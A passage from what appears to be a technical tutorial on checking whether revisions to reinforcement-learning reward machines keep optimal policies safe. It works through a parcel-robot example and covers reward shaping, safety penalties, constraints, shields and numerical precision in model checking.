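δ′ᵣ(u, σ) = δᵣ(u, σ) + γΦ(δᵤ(u, σ)) − Φ(u).

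Over n steps, the extra rewards add up to γⁿΦ(uₙ) − Φ(u₀), because the intermediate terms cancel. If γ is below 1, the first term vanishes as n grows, so every policy's total reward changes by the same amount, −Φ(u₀). The width in the reuse bound is therefore 0. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the action gaps also stay the same and near-optimal policies remain near-optimal. All the safety results for the old machine then hold for the new one.

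Suppose the parcel robot's designer rewards progress by adding 2 to the original machine for reaching the lane. The short route's expected total reward rises to 2 + 9 = 11, and the optimal policy takes that route, entering the zone in one run out of ten. If the designer instead makes 2 the lane's potential, the machine subtracts it on the next step. A delivery from the lane then gives 8, entering the zone gives −2, and the short route's expected total reward is 2 + 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 2 = 9, as before.

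Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of extra reward preserves the optimal policies in every environment. In a particular environment, many more revisions are harmless, such as the bonus of 0.5.

The guarantee fails if a run ends with some potential left over. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) describes an agent that can end its run in one of two states. The first has reward 0 and potential 1,000, and the second has reward 100 and potential 10. With shaping, ending in the first state is optimal for every γ above 10/99. Setting the potential to 0 wherever a run stops, including at a time limit, fixes this. Under total reward, a robot can also keep its potential by never finishing. If it could park in the lane forever and the lane had a potential above 10, parking would be better than delivering.

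Toro Icarte and colleagues compute potentials automatically. They treat the reward machine as a small MDP in which the agent can choose any event, solve it by value iteration, and use the negative of each state's value as its potential. In their coffee task with γ = 0.9, this gives the agent 0.1 for every step on which it holds the coffee, and 1 for breaking a decoration. The optimal policies have not changed, because 0.1 per step forever, discounted, is also worth 1, but the reward for breaking a decoration would alarm a designer who looks for rewarded violations.

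A time limit can make this reward favor an unsafe action. Suppose the agent holds the coffee but can't reach the office in the ten steps that remain. Unless the final potential is set to 0, waiting earns about 0.65 and breaking a decoration earns 1, while the unshaped machine gives 0 for both.

Shaping can't make an unsafe optimum safe either. With γ = 0.99, a designer might give the "dead" state a potential of −20 as a penalty. The robot loses 19.8 on entering the zone but then earns 0.2 on every later step, and the discounted sum of those rewards is exactly 19.8, which cancels the penalty.

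### When do two machines produce the same behaviour?

A revision can also rearrange a machine so much that it's hard to tell by inspection whether it still does the same thing. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, give a precise test. They describe a policy by what it does in each environment state after each possible sequence of labels, without mentioning the machine's states. Two machines are policy-equivalent in a given environment if their optimal policies have the same description. Machines that give the same rewards for the same labels are always policy-equivalent, but the converse is false.

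The optimal policies in this definition maximise reward plus λ times the policy's entropy, a bonus for randomness. The bonus makes the optimal policy unique, which rules out ties, but it also makes the policy take every action occasionally. With λ = 1 and total reward, the parcel robot takes the short route with probability 0.27 under the original machine and 0.37 under the revised machine with b = 0.5. The two machines are therefore not policy-equivalent, although the long route is the only reward-optimal policy under both.

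The definition is still useful for a safety check, because policy-equivalence turns out to be potential-based shaping in disguise. Let r(x, a) be the average reward of action a in state x of the joint product, and W(x) the highest value, including the entropy bonus, from x onwards. The optimal policy then satisfies

λ ln π(a | x) = r(x, a) + γE[W(x′)] − W(x).

If two machines with rewards r₁ and r₂ have the same π, subtracting one equation from the other gives

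r₂(x, a) − r₁(x, a) = γE[Φ(x′)] − Φ(x), with Φ = W₁ − W₂.

Averaged over next states, the old and revised rewards differ only by a potential-based shaping term. With γ below 1, the action gaps are therefore the same under both rewards, so the old verdicts on optimal and near-optimal policies still hold.

To test two known machines, a program computes both policies and compares them in every combination (s, u, u′) that a run can reach. Shehab and colleagues have the harder task of reconstructing an unknown machine from the agent's behaviour. They prove that label sequences of length |S| · n² are enough, where n is the largest number of states the machine may have. In a patrol task with 16 cells and four machine states, the bound is 256, but sequences of length six were enough.

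One of their examples shows a simplification that a separate monitor guards against. A robot has to stack blocks in one configuration, then another, while avoiding a third. The true machine has one final state for success and another for having passed through the forbidden configuration. The algorithm found a smaller machine that merges these two states and produces the same policy, because nothing the robot does in either state affects its reward.

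### Machines written by language models

In ARM-FM, a system by Creus Castanyer and colleagues, one language model writes a reward machine and another criticises it. The system produces revisions of all these kinds. The two models needed three rounds for a task with a key and a door. In other tasks a person had to step in, as with the robot-arm rewards. One machine had no transition for dropping the key, and another gave too few intermediate rewards. The models also write the labelling functions as short Python programs.

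The critic uses a written checklist to look for missing events, unreachable states and unintended loops in the reward machine. The checklist also requires it to ensure that the reward sizes "do not allow for reward hacking", but it can only judge this by reading the machine, because it has no tool for calculating what an optimal agent would do.

Some of the published machines contain errors that a simple program would catch. In the machine for a Minecraft-like game, the rewards for stone, iron and diamond are attached to a transition that only collecting wood can trigger, so the machine as published rewards only wood. The agent learned the whole task, so the code used in training presumably differed. In another task, the label for entering the goal room is true whenever the agent is in the leftmost five columns, a definition marked as an example in a code comment.

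Creus Castanyer and colleagues give a theoretical guarantee that their machines preserve the optimal policy of the original task, provided that no loop in the machine earns a positive total and the final reward exceeds everything an agent can collect without finishing. Their proof sketch does not account for chance. If a run ends when the robot enters the zone, the reward of 2 for reaching the lane meets both conditions, since the machine has no rewarded loops and the final reward of 10 exceeds 2. But this reward makes the short route optimal, because the robot keeps the 2 even when that route fails.

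The rewards around their loops also cancel only without discounting. One machine gives 0.2 for picking up a key and −0.2 for losing it, but the agent trained with γ = 0.99. Holding the key for ten steps and then dropping it gives a net discounted reward of about 0.02. Keeping the key gives more, so the agent has no reason to repeat the loop, but the rewards are not the exact shaping that the argument depends on.

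Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, measured how reliably a language model writes reward machines. Gemma-4-31B wrote machines for twelve tasks, ten times each. Of the 120 machines, 114 matched an expert's version and the other six were malformed. When the model received the expert's list of events, all 120 matched if it wrote a separate machine for each part of a task and a program combined them, but only 87 matched if it wrote each machine in one piece.

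These are good results, but a match means only that both machines accept the same label sequences, up to length 15. The test ignores reward values. The parcel machines with b = 0 and b = 2 accept the same sequences, so they would count as a perfect match. Parac and Ardon also trained their agents on the expert-written machines, so the experiments don't show how an agent behaves under a generated machine.

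In their system, a vision model supplies the labels. It was right 99.6% of the time in a simple grid world, but only 85.7% in a robot-arm environment, and 59% for whether a window was fully open. Small error rates matter because one wrong label can also make the machine's later states wrong. In a grid task that forbids certain objects, flipping 2% of the labels put a machine that treats them as correct into the wrong state in 37% of runs.

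Parac and Ardon therefore track a probability for each machine state and base the reward on these probabilities. This made their agents more robust but complicates a safety check. The reward no longer depends on a single machine state, and the finite product no longer describes the reward exactly.

Neither system calculates whether an optimal policy would break a safety rule. This step would be easy to add for the grid worlds. Parac and Ardon's grid has 64 cells and ten layouts, so a model checker could test each proposed machine before training and return the most dangerous optimal policy to the model that wrote the machine. The reuse bound could make a new check unnecessary for small changes to the rewards. The robot arms and three-dimensional rooms have continuous states, so checking them would first require building a finite model of them.

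## How can the reward be repaired when the check fails?

The parcel machine with b = 2 fails the check. The quickest repair is to cut the bonus below 10/9, which makes the long route optimal again. But a smaller bonus also weakens the incentive for speed where speed does no harm. If driving fast on a safe road carries an energy penalty of 1.5, the robot would do it for a bonus of 2 but not for a bonus of 1. A designer who wants to keep the bonus can penalize violations, redesign the rewards more broadly, or stop relying on the reward for safety. Each repaired machine is a new revision, so it must be checked again.

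### Charging for a violation

Suppose the machine gives a reward of −c when it reads "zone". The short route then earns 0.9(10 + b) − 0.1c, and the long route still earns 10. The long route is the only optimal one when

c > 9b − 10,

so with b = 2 the penalty must exceed 8. The Pareto curve gave the same number as an exchange rate between reward and safety.

For a safe reward R, a bonus b and a risk p, the penalty must exceed b(1 − p)/p − R. Smaller risks need larger penalties because the robot incurs them less often. If the short route led into the zone only once in a thousand runs, a bonus of 2 would require a penalty above 1,988.

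A penalty just above the threshold passes the check with almost no margin. With b = 2, the figures are:

| Penalty c | Reward of the short route | Gap of the short route | p_max | Largest ε for a violation probability of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 0 | 0.1 | none |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | none |
| 9 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 18 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

A penalty of 18 restores the margin that the original machine had without a bonus.

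The penalty must also be large enough for the learner's discount factor. With discounting, the condition becomes c > 9(10 + b) − 100γ², so c must exceed 9.99 when b = 2 and γ = 0.99. A penalty of 9 would therefore pass a check on undiscounted total reward but would be too small for this learner.

The reward machine should apply the penalty in every state from which the robot can still break the invariant. If the robot can keep driving after a delivery, a penalty for reading "zone" in the "delivered" state breaks the resulting tie. Any positive penalty is enough when the objective is total reward.

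PRISM rejects negative rewards in these queries. If every run ends, the designer can replace the penalty of c for a violation with a reward of c for each run that ends without one. This adds c to the value of every policy, so their order doesn't change. With c = 8, the long route earns 18 and the short route earns 0.9 × 20 = 18, the same tie as before.

### How large a penalty is always enough?

A designer who does not know the routes in advance may want a penalty that works for any reward within a given range. Thomas, Luo and Ma derive one for environments without randomness in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022). They call a state irrecoverable if it is not a violation but every sequence of actions from it leads to one, such as when a car is moving too fast to stop before hitting a pedestrian. An action is unsafe if it leads to a violation or an irrecoverable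 state.

Let each step earn between r_min and r_max, and let H be the largest number of steps from an unsafe action to the violation. After the violation, the agent receives −C at every step forever. An unsafe action then earns at most r_max for H steps and −C from then on, which is worth

(r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H) / (1 − γ).

A safe action allows the agent to avoid violations forever and so earns at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is therefore always better if

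C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 for H = 10, 1.7 for H = 100 and 99.8 for H = 459. The last value applies to the robot that skips its brake service and rolls into the zone at step 459. For that robot, a C just over 0.008 would be enough, because it earns almost as much by behaving safely. The lemma's bound is much higher because it must also hold when the safe alternative earns the minimum reward at every step.

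Randomness makes the problem harder because an agent may gain a lot of reward for a tiny increase in risk. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension that treats an action as safe if its lowest achievable risk is below p, and assumes that every other action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula for C works only if qγ^H is greater than p. In a finite model, q can exceed p, although they remark that it cannot, which would leave no usable penalty. In the parcel example, no action has a risk between 0 and 0.1, so one can set p = 0.01 and q = 0.1.

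Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, include this difference in risk in their penalty. They consider undiscounted tasks in which every run under an optimal policy ends, and entering an unsafe state ends it at once. Their "Minmax penalty" depends on two properties of the environment:

- The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps to the end of a run, over all starting states and all deterministic policies whose runs are certain to end.
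- The controllability C measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, take the state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most. C is the smallest such difference over all pairs.

If the reward for entering an unsafe state is below

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D/C},

where R_min and R_max bound the reward of a step, every optimal policy minimises the probability of a violation. The argument is short. Two policies can differ by at most (R_max − R_min) · D in the other rewards they collect, provided that 0 lies between R_min and R_max. A less safe policy pays the penalty more often by at least C, so a penalty above the quotient cancels any advantage.

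For the parcel robot with b = 2, step rewards range from 0 to 12, D is 4 and C is 0.1. The formula gives a penalty of 480, sixty times the exact threshold. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe. This is true in a small deterministic example of theirs, where the threshold is exactly 2, but not for the parcel robot, where a penalty of 9 is enough. The minimum that defines C should also cover only pairs of policies that differ in safety, because if the robot could choose between two equally safe roads, C would be 0 and the penalty infinite.

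When a finite model is available, neither bound is needed. A designer can choose a penalty, compute p_max with a model checker, and raise or lower the penalty based on the result.

### Learning with a penalty

D and C involve all policies, so a learner cannot easily measure them. The ROSARL algorithm tracks the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far and uses their difference as the penalty. It leaves out C, which is 1 in a deterministic task whose safe goals are reachable.

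For the parcel robot with b = 2, the estimated penalty would be about 12, well above 8. If the risk were one in a thousand, the robot would need a penalty of 1,988, but the estimate would still start at about 12. Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect the estimate to rise whenever the agent enters an unsafe state. But with their learning rate of 0.1, it would rise only after the value of the lane fell below 0, which would take about seven unsafe entries in quick succession. The method therefore seems least reliable when violations are rare.

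The experiments put the agent in danger more often. In a grid world with lava, a random action replaced the agent's own with probability 0.25. Among fixed penalties from 0 to 5, small ones led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. With more randomness, the learned penalty grew, but the failure rate also rose because the agent started next to the lava.

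In a harder test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, and any collision ended the run. An ordinary learning algorithm and two algorithms designed to respect safety constraints all collected high rewards but kept colliding. With the learned penalty, the ordinary algorithm collided far less often and still reached the goal, though it collected less reward, partly because the robot also got reward for moving directly towards the goal.

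Thomas and colleagues tested their penalty on four simulated walking and running robots, where a violation meant falling over or, for one robot, touching the ground with its head. Their algorithm learns a model of the robot's movements and simulates ten steps ahead, so it can encounter many violations in simulation first. It earned at least as much reward as several safety-oriented algorithms that learn without a model, with a fraction of their violations. Raising C reduced violations further but slowed learning of the task.

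In theory, a penalty above the threshold doesn't change which safe policy is best, since a robot that never breaks the invariant never receives the penalty. But a large penalty can interfere with learning. A robot that has lost 480 for one mistake may avoid everything near where it happened, including good safe routes. It may also struggle to distinguish a route worth 10 from one worth 10.2 when its other estimates run into the hundreds.

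### When no route is entirely safe

Suppose the long route also leads into the zone in one run out of a hundred, and a run through the zone still earns only the penalty. With b = 2, the long route earns 9.9 − 0.01c and the short one 10.8 − 0.1c, so the robot prefers the long route if c is above 10. No penalty can bring the violation probability below 0.01, because every policy has at least that probability of a violation. This is why Nangue Tasse and colleagues define a safe policy as one with the lowest possible violation probability, though even that probability may be unacceptable.

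A penalty also gives poor control over intermediate levels of risk. A designer may tolerate a violation probability of 0.05, but every penalty below 10 gives 0.1 and every penalty above 10 gives 0.01. At exactly 10, the routes tie and p_max is 0.1.

If the robot can also wait in the depot forever, which is safe and earns nothing, waiting is better than either route once c exceeds 990. The robot then keeps the invariant but never delivers a parcel. After adding a large penalty, the designer should therefore check the probability of completing the task as well as p_max.

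### Changing the reward as little as possible

A penalty changes one number in the machine, but other changes could be smaller or leave the robot with a better policy. Banihashem and colleagues turn the search for them into an optimisation problem. The designer lists the admissible actions in each state. Let R̄ be the original reward function, R the new one and ρ(π, R̄) the discounted reward that policy π earns under the original function, scaled by 1 − γ. The designer solves

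min over R of max over π of ‖R̄ − R‖₂ − λρ(π, R̄),

where π ranges over the deterministic policies less than ε below the optimum under R. All of these policies must be admissible. The first term is the size of the change, summed over states and actions as a Euclidean distance. The second rewards good performance on the original task, with λ setting its importance. The maximum over π stands for the worst case.

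For a safety invariant, the admissible actions are those left after a program deletes every action that could lead to a violation. In the depot, only "long" is left.

Ignoring discounting, suppose b = 2 and the long route should earn 0.1 more than the short one. The smallest change raises the reward of each of the four actions on the long route by 0.15 and lowers the reward of each of the two actions on the short route by the same amount. The long route then earns 10.6 and the short one 10.5. The size of this change is 0.15 · √6 ≈ 0.37. A penalty of 9 is a change of size 0.9, because it lowers the average reward for leaving the lane by that amount. But the reward machine cannot implement the smaller change, because the first road state and the lane both have an empty label and the machine must give the same reward for entering either. To use this method on a reward machine, a designer must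 either add labels or restrict R to rewards that the machine can express.

If the designer already knows which policy the agent should adopt, a good approximate solution is easy to compute. The hard part is choosing among the admissible policies, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of states. The problem stays NP-hard even if the designer accepts a reward change larger than the smallest possible one by a factor slightly below √(|S| · |A|), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. It becomes easy if actions do not affect the next state, because the designer can then treat each state separately.

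They also give upper and lower bounds on the best achievable result. The change to the reward and the loss in performance, taken together, are at least proportional to the reward that the best admissible policy gives up under the original function. If safety requires giving up a lot of that reward, the repair must therefore involve a large change to the reward, a large loss in performance, or both.

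Their own algorithm starts from the best admissible policy, then forbids one of that policy's actions at a time and keeps the result if the objective improves. On three small grid worlds, it did at least as well as inducing the best admissible policy. In one of them, it led the agent to a goal worth 5 instead of one worth 10, because this required a smaller change to the reward. A simpler method did worse on a map with a cliff, where its agent moved back and forth between the start and the cell below, which is admissible but never completes the task.

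The guarantee covers only deterministic policies, so the designer should repeat the test for near-optimal policies on the new machine.

### Rewards that survive a tie

In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) study how a designer can avoid relying on which of several equally good policies the agent chooses. Their main application is computer security, where a defender places decoys in a network to lure an attacker away from real targets. The defender may add rewards at certain states, within a fixed total budget, and receives a payoff of 1 when the attacker reaches one of those states.

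In one example, an attacker on a grid can reach a goal worth 3 or a goal worth 2, and the defender can place a decoy worth up to 1 on the way to the second goal. With a decoy worth 1, both paths are worth 3, and the defender earns 1 if the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour and 0 otherwise. With a smaller decoy, the attacker always chooses the first goal. So the defender's best result is 1 under the optimistic assumption about ties and 0 under the pessimistic one, much as p_min and p_max can differ for a reward machine.

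A common remedy is to change the rewards slightly so that the best policy becomes unique. But if two paths pass the same rewards, no allocation of added rewards can separate them. Wu and colleagues therefore look for an "interior-point allocation". Under such an allocation, a policy that is best for the defender stays optimal for the attacker after any change to the added rewards whose absolute values sum to at most c, for some positive c. The largest such c is the margin. Other policies may be equally good for the attacker, but the defender earns the same from all of them.

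Such an allocation exists exactly when the defender can reach the best optimistic result without spending the whole budget. In the grid example, a budget of 1 is not enough, but 1.01 is. The paper also proves that if any optimal allocation is robust to ties, an interior-point allocation exists too. A mixed-integer linear program finds the one with the largest margin.

These allocations also limit the damage from near-optimal behaviour. If the attacker's reward is within δ of the optimum, the defender still gets at least a fraction

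1 − δ/g

of the best result, where g is the difference in the attacker's reward between the best deterministic policy and the best one that is not optimal.

For the parcel robot with b = 2, the designer could add x to the reward for a late delivery, which only the long route produces. The long route is optimal when x is at least 0.8, but a budget of exactly 0.8 leaves a tie. With x = 1.8, g is 1, so a robot whose expected reward is within 0.05 of the optimum takes the long route with probability at least 0.95 and violates the invariant with probability at most 0.005. However, a late delivery now earns 11.8 and a quick one 12, which cuts the bonus for quick delivery from 2 to 0.2.

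The experiments show how much a standard solution can depend on favourable ties. On a grid of 36 cells, the defender's predicted result was 0.433 under both the standard and the robust allocation. When the attacker could lose up to 0.001 and chose the worst policy for the defender, the result fell to 0.107 under the standard allocation and 0.379 under the robust one. In a model of a network attack, the predicted result was 0.655 under both, but the standard allocation gave only about 0.248 at every tolerance tested. The robust allocation did not lower the defender's predicted result, though it used more of the budget.

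The guarantee depends on where the designer can place rewards. Wu and colleagues give an example with two equally good paths to the only rewarded state, where the designer cares about a cell on just one of them. No reward at the end can break the tie. Similarly, if two equally good roads led to the customer and one crossed the closed zone, a larger reward for delivery would not make the agent prefer the other road. The machine would have to reward or penalise something that happens on only one of them.

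### Safety as a constraint

The designer can limit the probability of a violation, rather than penalising violations in the reward, and maximise the reward subject to that limit. If the model is known, the linear program over expected visit counts solves this problem, and the bonus can no longer raise the probability of a violation above the limit. The designer has to choose a limit that some policy can meet, and the best policy may have to choose some actions at random.

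Learning algorithms often handle a constraint with an adjustable penalty, called a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm raises the penalty while violations are above the limit and lowers it while they are below. For the parcel robot with b = 2 and a limit of 0.05, the penalty moves towards 8. Just below 8, the robot takes the short route and its violation probability is 0.1. Just above 8, it takes the long route and the probability is 0. The average over training may be 0.05, but the final policy could take either route. The guarantee applies only to the exact solution of the constrained problem. In the obstacle experiment by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, two constrained algorithms with a limit of 0 still had fairly high failure rates.

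With constraints more general than safety invariants, there can be no optimal policy. ω-regular conditions, which a finite automaton can check on infinite runs, include safety invariants but also requirements such as "the robot goes in for inspection at some point". Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 per step of work and nothing during the single step of an inspection. With a discount factor γ below 1, an inspection at step n reduces the discounted return by γⁿ, so postponing it by another step always increases the return. But postponing it forever violates the requirement. No policy that meets the requirement is therefore optimal, although some come arbitrarily close to the upper limit on the return.

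When reward is averaged over the long run instead of discounted, an optimal policy can exist but need unlimited memory. For example, a robot that must be inspected infinitely often can go in at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and its average reward still approaches 1. A policy with finite memory has to go in at some minimum frequency, so its average stays below 1.

In a safety check, the statement "every optimal policy obeys the rule" can therefore be true simply because there are no optimal policies. Adding a deadline fixes this, because "at least one inspection in every 200 steps" is a safety invariant that a monitor can track by counting. If an invariant must hold with certainty, deleting the unsafe actions leaves an ordinary finite model, and the earlier conditions for an optimal policy apply to it.

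### Safety first, reward second

With a priority order, which needs no limit, the agent first maximizes the probability of staying safe and uses the reward only to choose among the policies that achieve that maximum. If the model is known, the designer can compute such a policy by pruning, as in the lexicographic games.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show why a single reward cannot express this preference in general. They start from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that preferences between lotteries over outcomes can be represented by the expected value of a single number if they satisfy four axioms. One axiom, Continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

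Their "Safety First" axiom introduces an outcome so bad that any lottery with a positive chance of it is worse than every lottery without it. Let A be a quick delivery, B a slow one and C an entry into the zone. A lottery between A and C is worse than B if C has any chance of occurring, and better than B if that chance is 0. No such lottery is exactly as good as B, so Continuity fails. Representing the preference then takes two numbers, with safety compared first and reward used only to break ties.

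This is consistent with the results on penalties. In the parcel example, the necessary penalty is b(1 − p)/p − R, which is finite for every risk p but grows without limit as p approaches 0. So a penalty can enforce safety in one known finite environment, but no single penalty does so in all of them. A change to the map can make an adequate penalty too small, so it makes sense to repeat the check when the environment changes as well as when the machine does.

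Shakerinava and colleagues also report that optimal policies under a priority order, unlike those under constraints, keep many convenient properties of ordinary optimal policies. The parcel robot's coin toss is one example of this difference.

An agent can learn by trial and error to put safety before reward. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that estimates each action's safety value and reward value separately. In each state, the agent considers only actions whose safety value is within a tolerance τ of the best, and takes the one with the highest reward value. They prove that this converges to an optimal policy for the priority order if the model is finite, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, τ is small enough, and some standard conditions hold.

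τ is "small enough" if it is below the smallest difference between the values of two actions. This presumably refers only to differences above 0, because a literal reading would rule out ties, and the reward matters only when actions tie in safety. For the parcel robot, τ has to be below 0.1, or the agent will still consider the short route and choose it for its higher reward. If the risk were one in a thousand, τ would have to be below 0.001, and the agent would need very precise estimates. For any τ, the eventual loss in the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), which is 100τ when γ = 0.99.

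Skalse and colleagues prove safety only for the policy the agent finally learns. Their proof requires the agent to keep trying every action, so the robot has to enter the closed zone repeatedly while it learns to avoid it.

A strict priority can also be stricter than the designer intends. If the long route had a risk of one in a million and the robot could wait safely in the depot, it would never deliver anything. Most people would accept that risk for a parcel service, but they would have to specify it as a tolerance or a limit.

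### Removing the unsafe actions

A shield is a program that runs alongside the agent and blocks unsafe actions. To build one for an invariant, the designer uses the deletion procedure that gave V_safe. The shield tracks the monitor's state and allows only the actions that remain after the deletion, so in the depot it blocks "short".

The guarantee then covers every policy, including the random choices an agent makes early in training, and holds for any bonus and any discount factor. To build the shield, the designer needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If the model omits a possible transition, such as a side road into the zone, the guarantee no longer holds.

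A shield lowers the parcel robot's reward by 0.8 when b = 2, as does any other method that keeps the invariant with certainty. If every route carries some risk, the deletion procedure may remove the initial state, and the designer has to allow some risky actions. Allowing an action whenever the robot could still keep the total risk below 5% afterwards does not limit the total, because the agent may take one acceptable risk after another. Ten detours with a risk of 4% each give a total risk of about 34%. The permissive synthesis of Dräger and colleagues avoids this by choosing the allowed actions together.

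A shield also leaves the faulty reward in place. An agent that trains behind it never experiences the short route, so training gives it no evidence that the route is dangerous. If training later continues with the shield off, the agent can discover that the short route yields 10.8. Adding a penalty of 18 to the reward machine as well would make the long route optimal even without the shield, and the shielded robot would never incur the penalty.

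## How far can the verdict be trusted when numbers are rounded and the model is uncertain?

The parcel robot's values are exact fractions, and its risk of entering the closed zone is exactly 0.1. On a larger product, a model checker usually works with rounded values, and the transition probabilities are estimates. Rounding or estimation errors can each reverse a verdict, because the check depends on which of two routes earns more, and the difference may be tiny.

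### When value iteration stops too early

Value iteration approaches the true values from below and stops when a round changes its estimates by less than a threshold, usually 10⁻⁶. When Volk and colleagues raised this threshold to 0.1 for the Orchard game, Storm returned a winning probability of 0.5815 instead of the correct 0.6314. This error of about 0.05 is smaller than the threshold, but the stopping rule doesn't guarantee that.

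*Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) gives an example in which value iteration stops with an error larger than its stopping threshold. One action succeeds with probability 0.1, fails with probability 0.1, and otherwise leaves the state unchanged, so repeating it eventually succeeds with probability 0.5. With a threshold of 0.05, value iteration stops at 0.42 because the last round added only 0.02, which leaves an error of 0.08. In general, if an attempt changes nothing with probability q, the remaining error is q/(1 − q) times the last change. Here q is 0.8, so the error is four times the last change.

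Slow processes make this much worse. Suppose the parcel robot's lane has a gate that opens with probability 0.0001 at each step, and the machine gives the bonus for any delivery through the lane, however long it takes. With b = 1.112, the short route is worth 0.9 × 11.112 = 10.0008, slightly more than the long route's 10. Value iteration with a threshold of 10⁻⁶ stops after about 69,000 rounds, when its value for the short route is still 0.01 too low. The long route then looks better, so the revision passes the check even though the optimal policy enters the zone in one run out of ten. If the gate were on the long route instead, the same error could make a safe revision fail.

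### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration runs a second value iteration that starts above the true values and moves down toward them. The true value always lies between the two results, so the program can stop when they are close enough. For probabilities, the upper iteration can start at 1. For rewards, it needs an upper bound from a separate calculation, and Hartmanns and Kaminski report that this bound tends to be so high that the iteration needs many more rounds.

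Waiting can also keep the upper bound from coming down. If the robot can wait in the depot and the upper iteration starts there at 100, waiting appears to preserve that value. To prevent this, the program first has to merge each group of states in which the robot can circle forever without reward into a single state, which takes extra memory.

Optimistic value iteration, Hartmanns and Kaminski's method, guesses the upper bound instead. It runs ordinary value iteration, adds a small amount to every result to form the guess, and runs one more round on the guess. If no value rises, the guess is a valid upper bound, because no action yields more than the value already assigned to its state. If every value rises, the guess was too low, and the program continues from the lower values with a smaller threshold. In the example above, the first guess is 0.47, and the next round raises it to 0.476,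 so it was too low. A later guess of 0.524 falls to 0.519, which proves that 0.524 is an upper bound on the true value of 0.5.

Obtaining this guarantee can take little extra time. In the tutorial by Volk and colleagues, optimistic value iteration solved the full Orchard game in 0.018 seconds, compared with 0.015 for ordinary value iteration.

Exact arithmetic avoids rounding. Storm can combine policy iteration with an exact solver for linear equations. Another method takes a rounded result, finds a nearby fraction and tests whether it solves the equations exactly. Hartmanns and Kaminski warn that computing with long fractions takes so much time that both methods are practical only for relatively small models.

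### Pruning with a tolerance

Rounding can make equal action values look slightly different, or slightly different values look equal. A pruning step that tests for equality may therefore delete an unsafe optimal action, causing the check to miss a violation. It may also keep a suboptimal action, causing the check to report a violation that no optimal policy commits.

Missing a violation is worse, and a tolerance prevents it. Suppose every computed value is within η of the true one. An action's computed gap is the difference between two such values, so it is off by at most 2η. Keeping every action whose computed gap is at most 2η therefore keeps every optimal action. In the earlier Python function, the last line becomes

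```
    return V[x] - q <= tol
```

with `tol` at least 2η, plus a little for rounding in the subtraction itself. If the model that remains cannot reach a violation, every optimal policy keeps the invariant. This last step needs only a graph search, so rounding cannot affect it.

If a violation is reachable, the result is inconclusive, because the action that causes it may have a true gap of up to 4η. The designer can repeat the calculation with a smaller η. But if η is already a millionth, it may be wiser to reject the machine, since a robot could break the invariant while losing only a few millionths of reward.

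The error bound has to hold in every state, because pruning compares actions in all of them. Interval iteration can stop as soon as the bounds for the initial state are close, even if the bounds elsewhere are still far apart. That is enough for computing V*, but not for pruning.

The reward bound also needs care in a multi-objective query for the most dangerous optimal policy. If the bound is set slightly above V*, no policy meets it, and a carelessly written script may report the missing result as a pass. Setting it slightly below V* can only overstate the risk.

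### An answer that another program can check

Precise methods don't help if the model checker has a bug, and researchers have found bugs in such tools. A certifying algorithm returns a certificate with its answer, which a much simpler program can verify. For multi-objective queries, the certificates come from Farkas' lemma, a basic result about linear inequalities. For a matrix A and a vector b, exactly one of the following is true:

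- some x ≥ 0 satisfies Ax ≤ b;
- some y ≥ 0 satisfies Aᵀy ≥ 0 and bᵀy < 0.

If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply each by some non-negative number and add the results to get an obvious contradiction.

Suppose the designer wants proof that with b = 1 no policy earns at least 10 and breaks the invariant with probability 0.01 or more. In terms of the expected visit counts y_L and y_S for the two routes, such a policy would have to satisfy

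- y_L + y_S ≤ 1, because the robot sets out only once;
- 10y_L + 9.9y_S ≥ 10, for the reward;
- 0.1y_S ≥ 0.01, for the violation probability.

Multiplying the first line by 10 gives 10y_L + 10y_S ≤ 10, while the other two lines add up to 10y_L + 10y_S ≥ 10.01. These two inequalities cannot both hold, so there is no such policy. The multipliers 10, 1 and 1 are the certificate, and anyone can check them by hand.

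The same certificate covers all near-optimal policies as well as the optimal ones the designer asked about. Under every policy, reward plus violation probability is at most 10, so a policy that earns at least 10 − ε breaks the invariant with probability at most ε.

In a larger model, the certificate has one number for each state and one for each bound in the query. The checker confirms, one action at a time, that no action yields more than its state's number. If the answer is instead that a suitable policy exists, the certificate consists of the expected visit counts, which the checker substitutes into the inequalities. A policy alone would be less convenient, because the checker would have to solve a system of equations to find out what the policy achieves.

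*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) gives such certificates for queries about reaching states, staying within a set of states, and long-run average reward. It does not cover total reward, but the lemma works in the parcel example because every run ends. The paper's prototype handled models with up to 14,727 states. On average, solving the linear program for a certificate took less than two seconds for every model, while building the model and the program took up to 72 seconds. Storm answered most of the same queries in under 0.1 seconds without producing certificates.

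The prototype also looks for a small part of the model that is enough to prove the answer, which could show a designer where a violation comes from. For a network protocol, it found a part with 0.6% of the states. Finding the smallest such part is hard, and many searches reached the five-minute limit.

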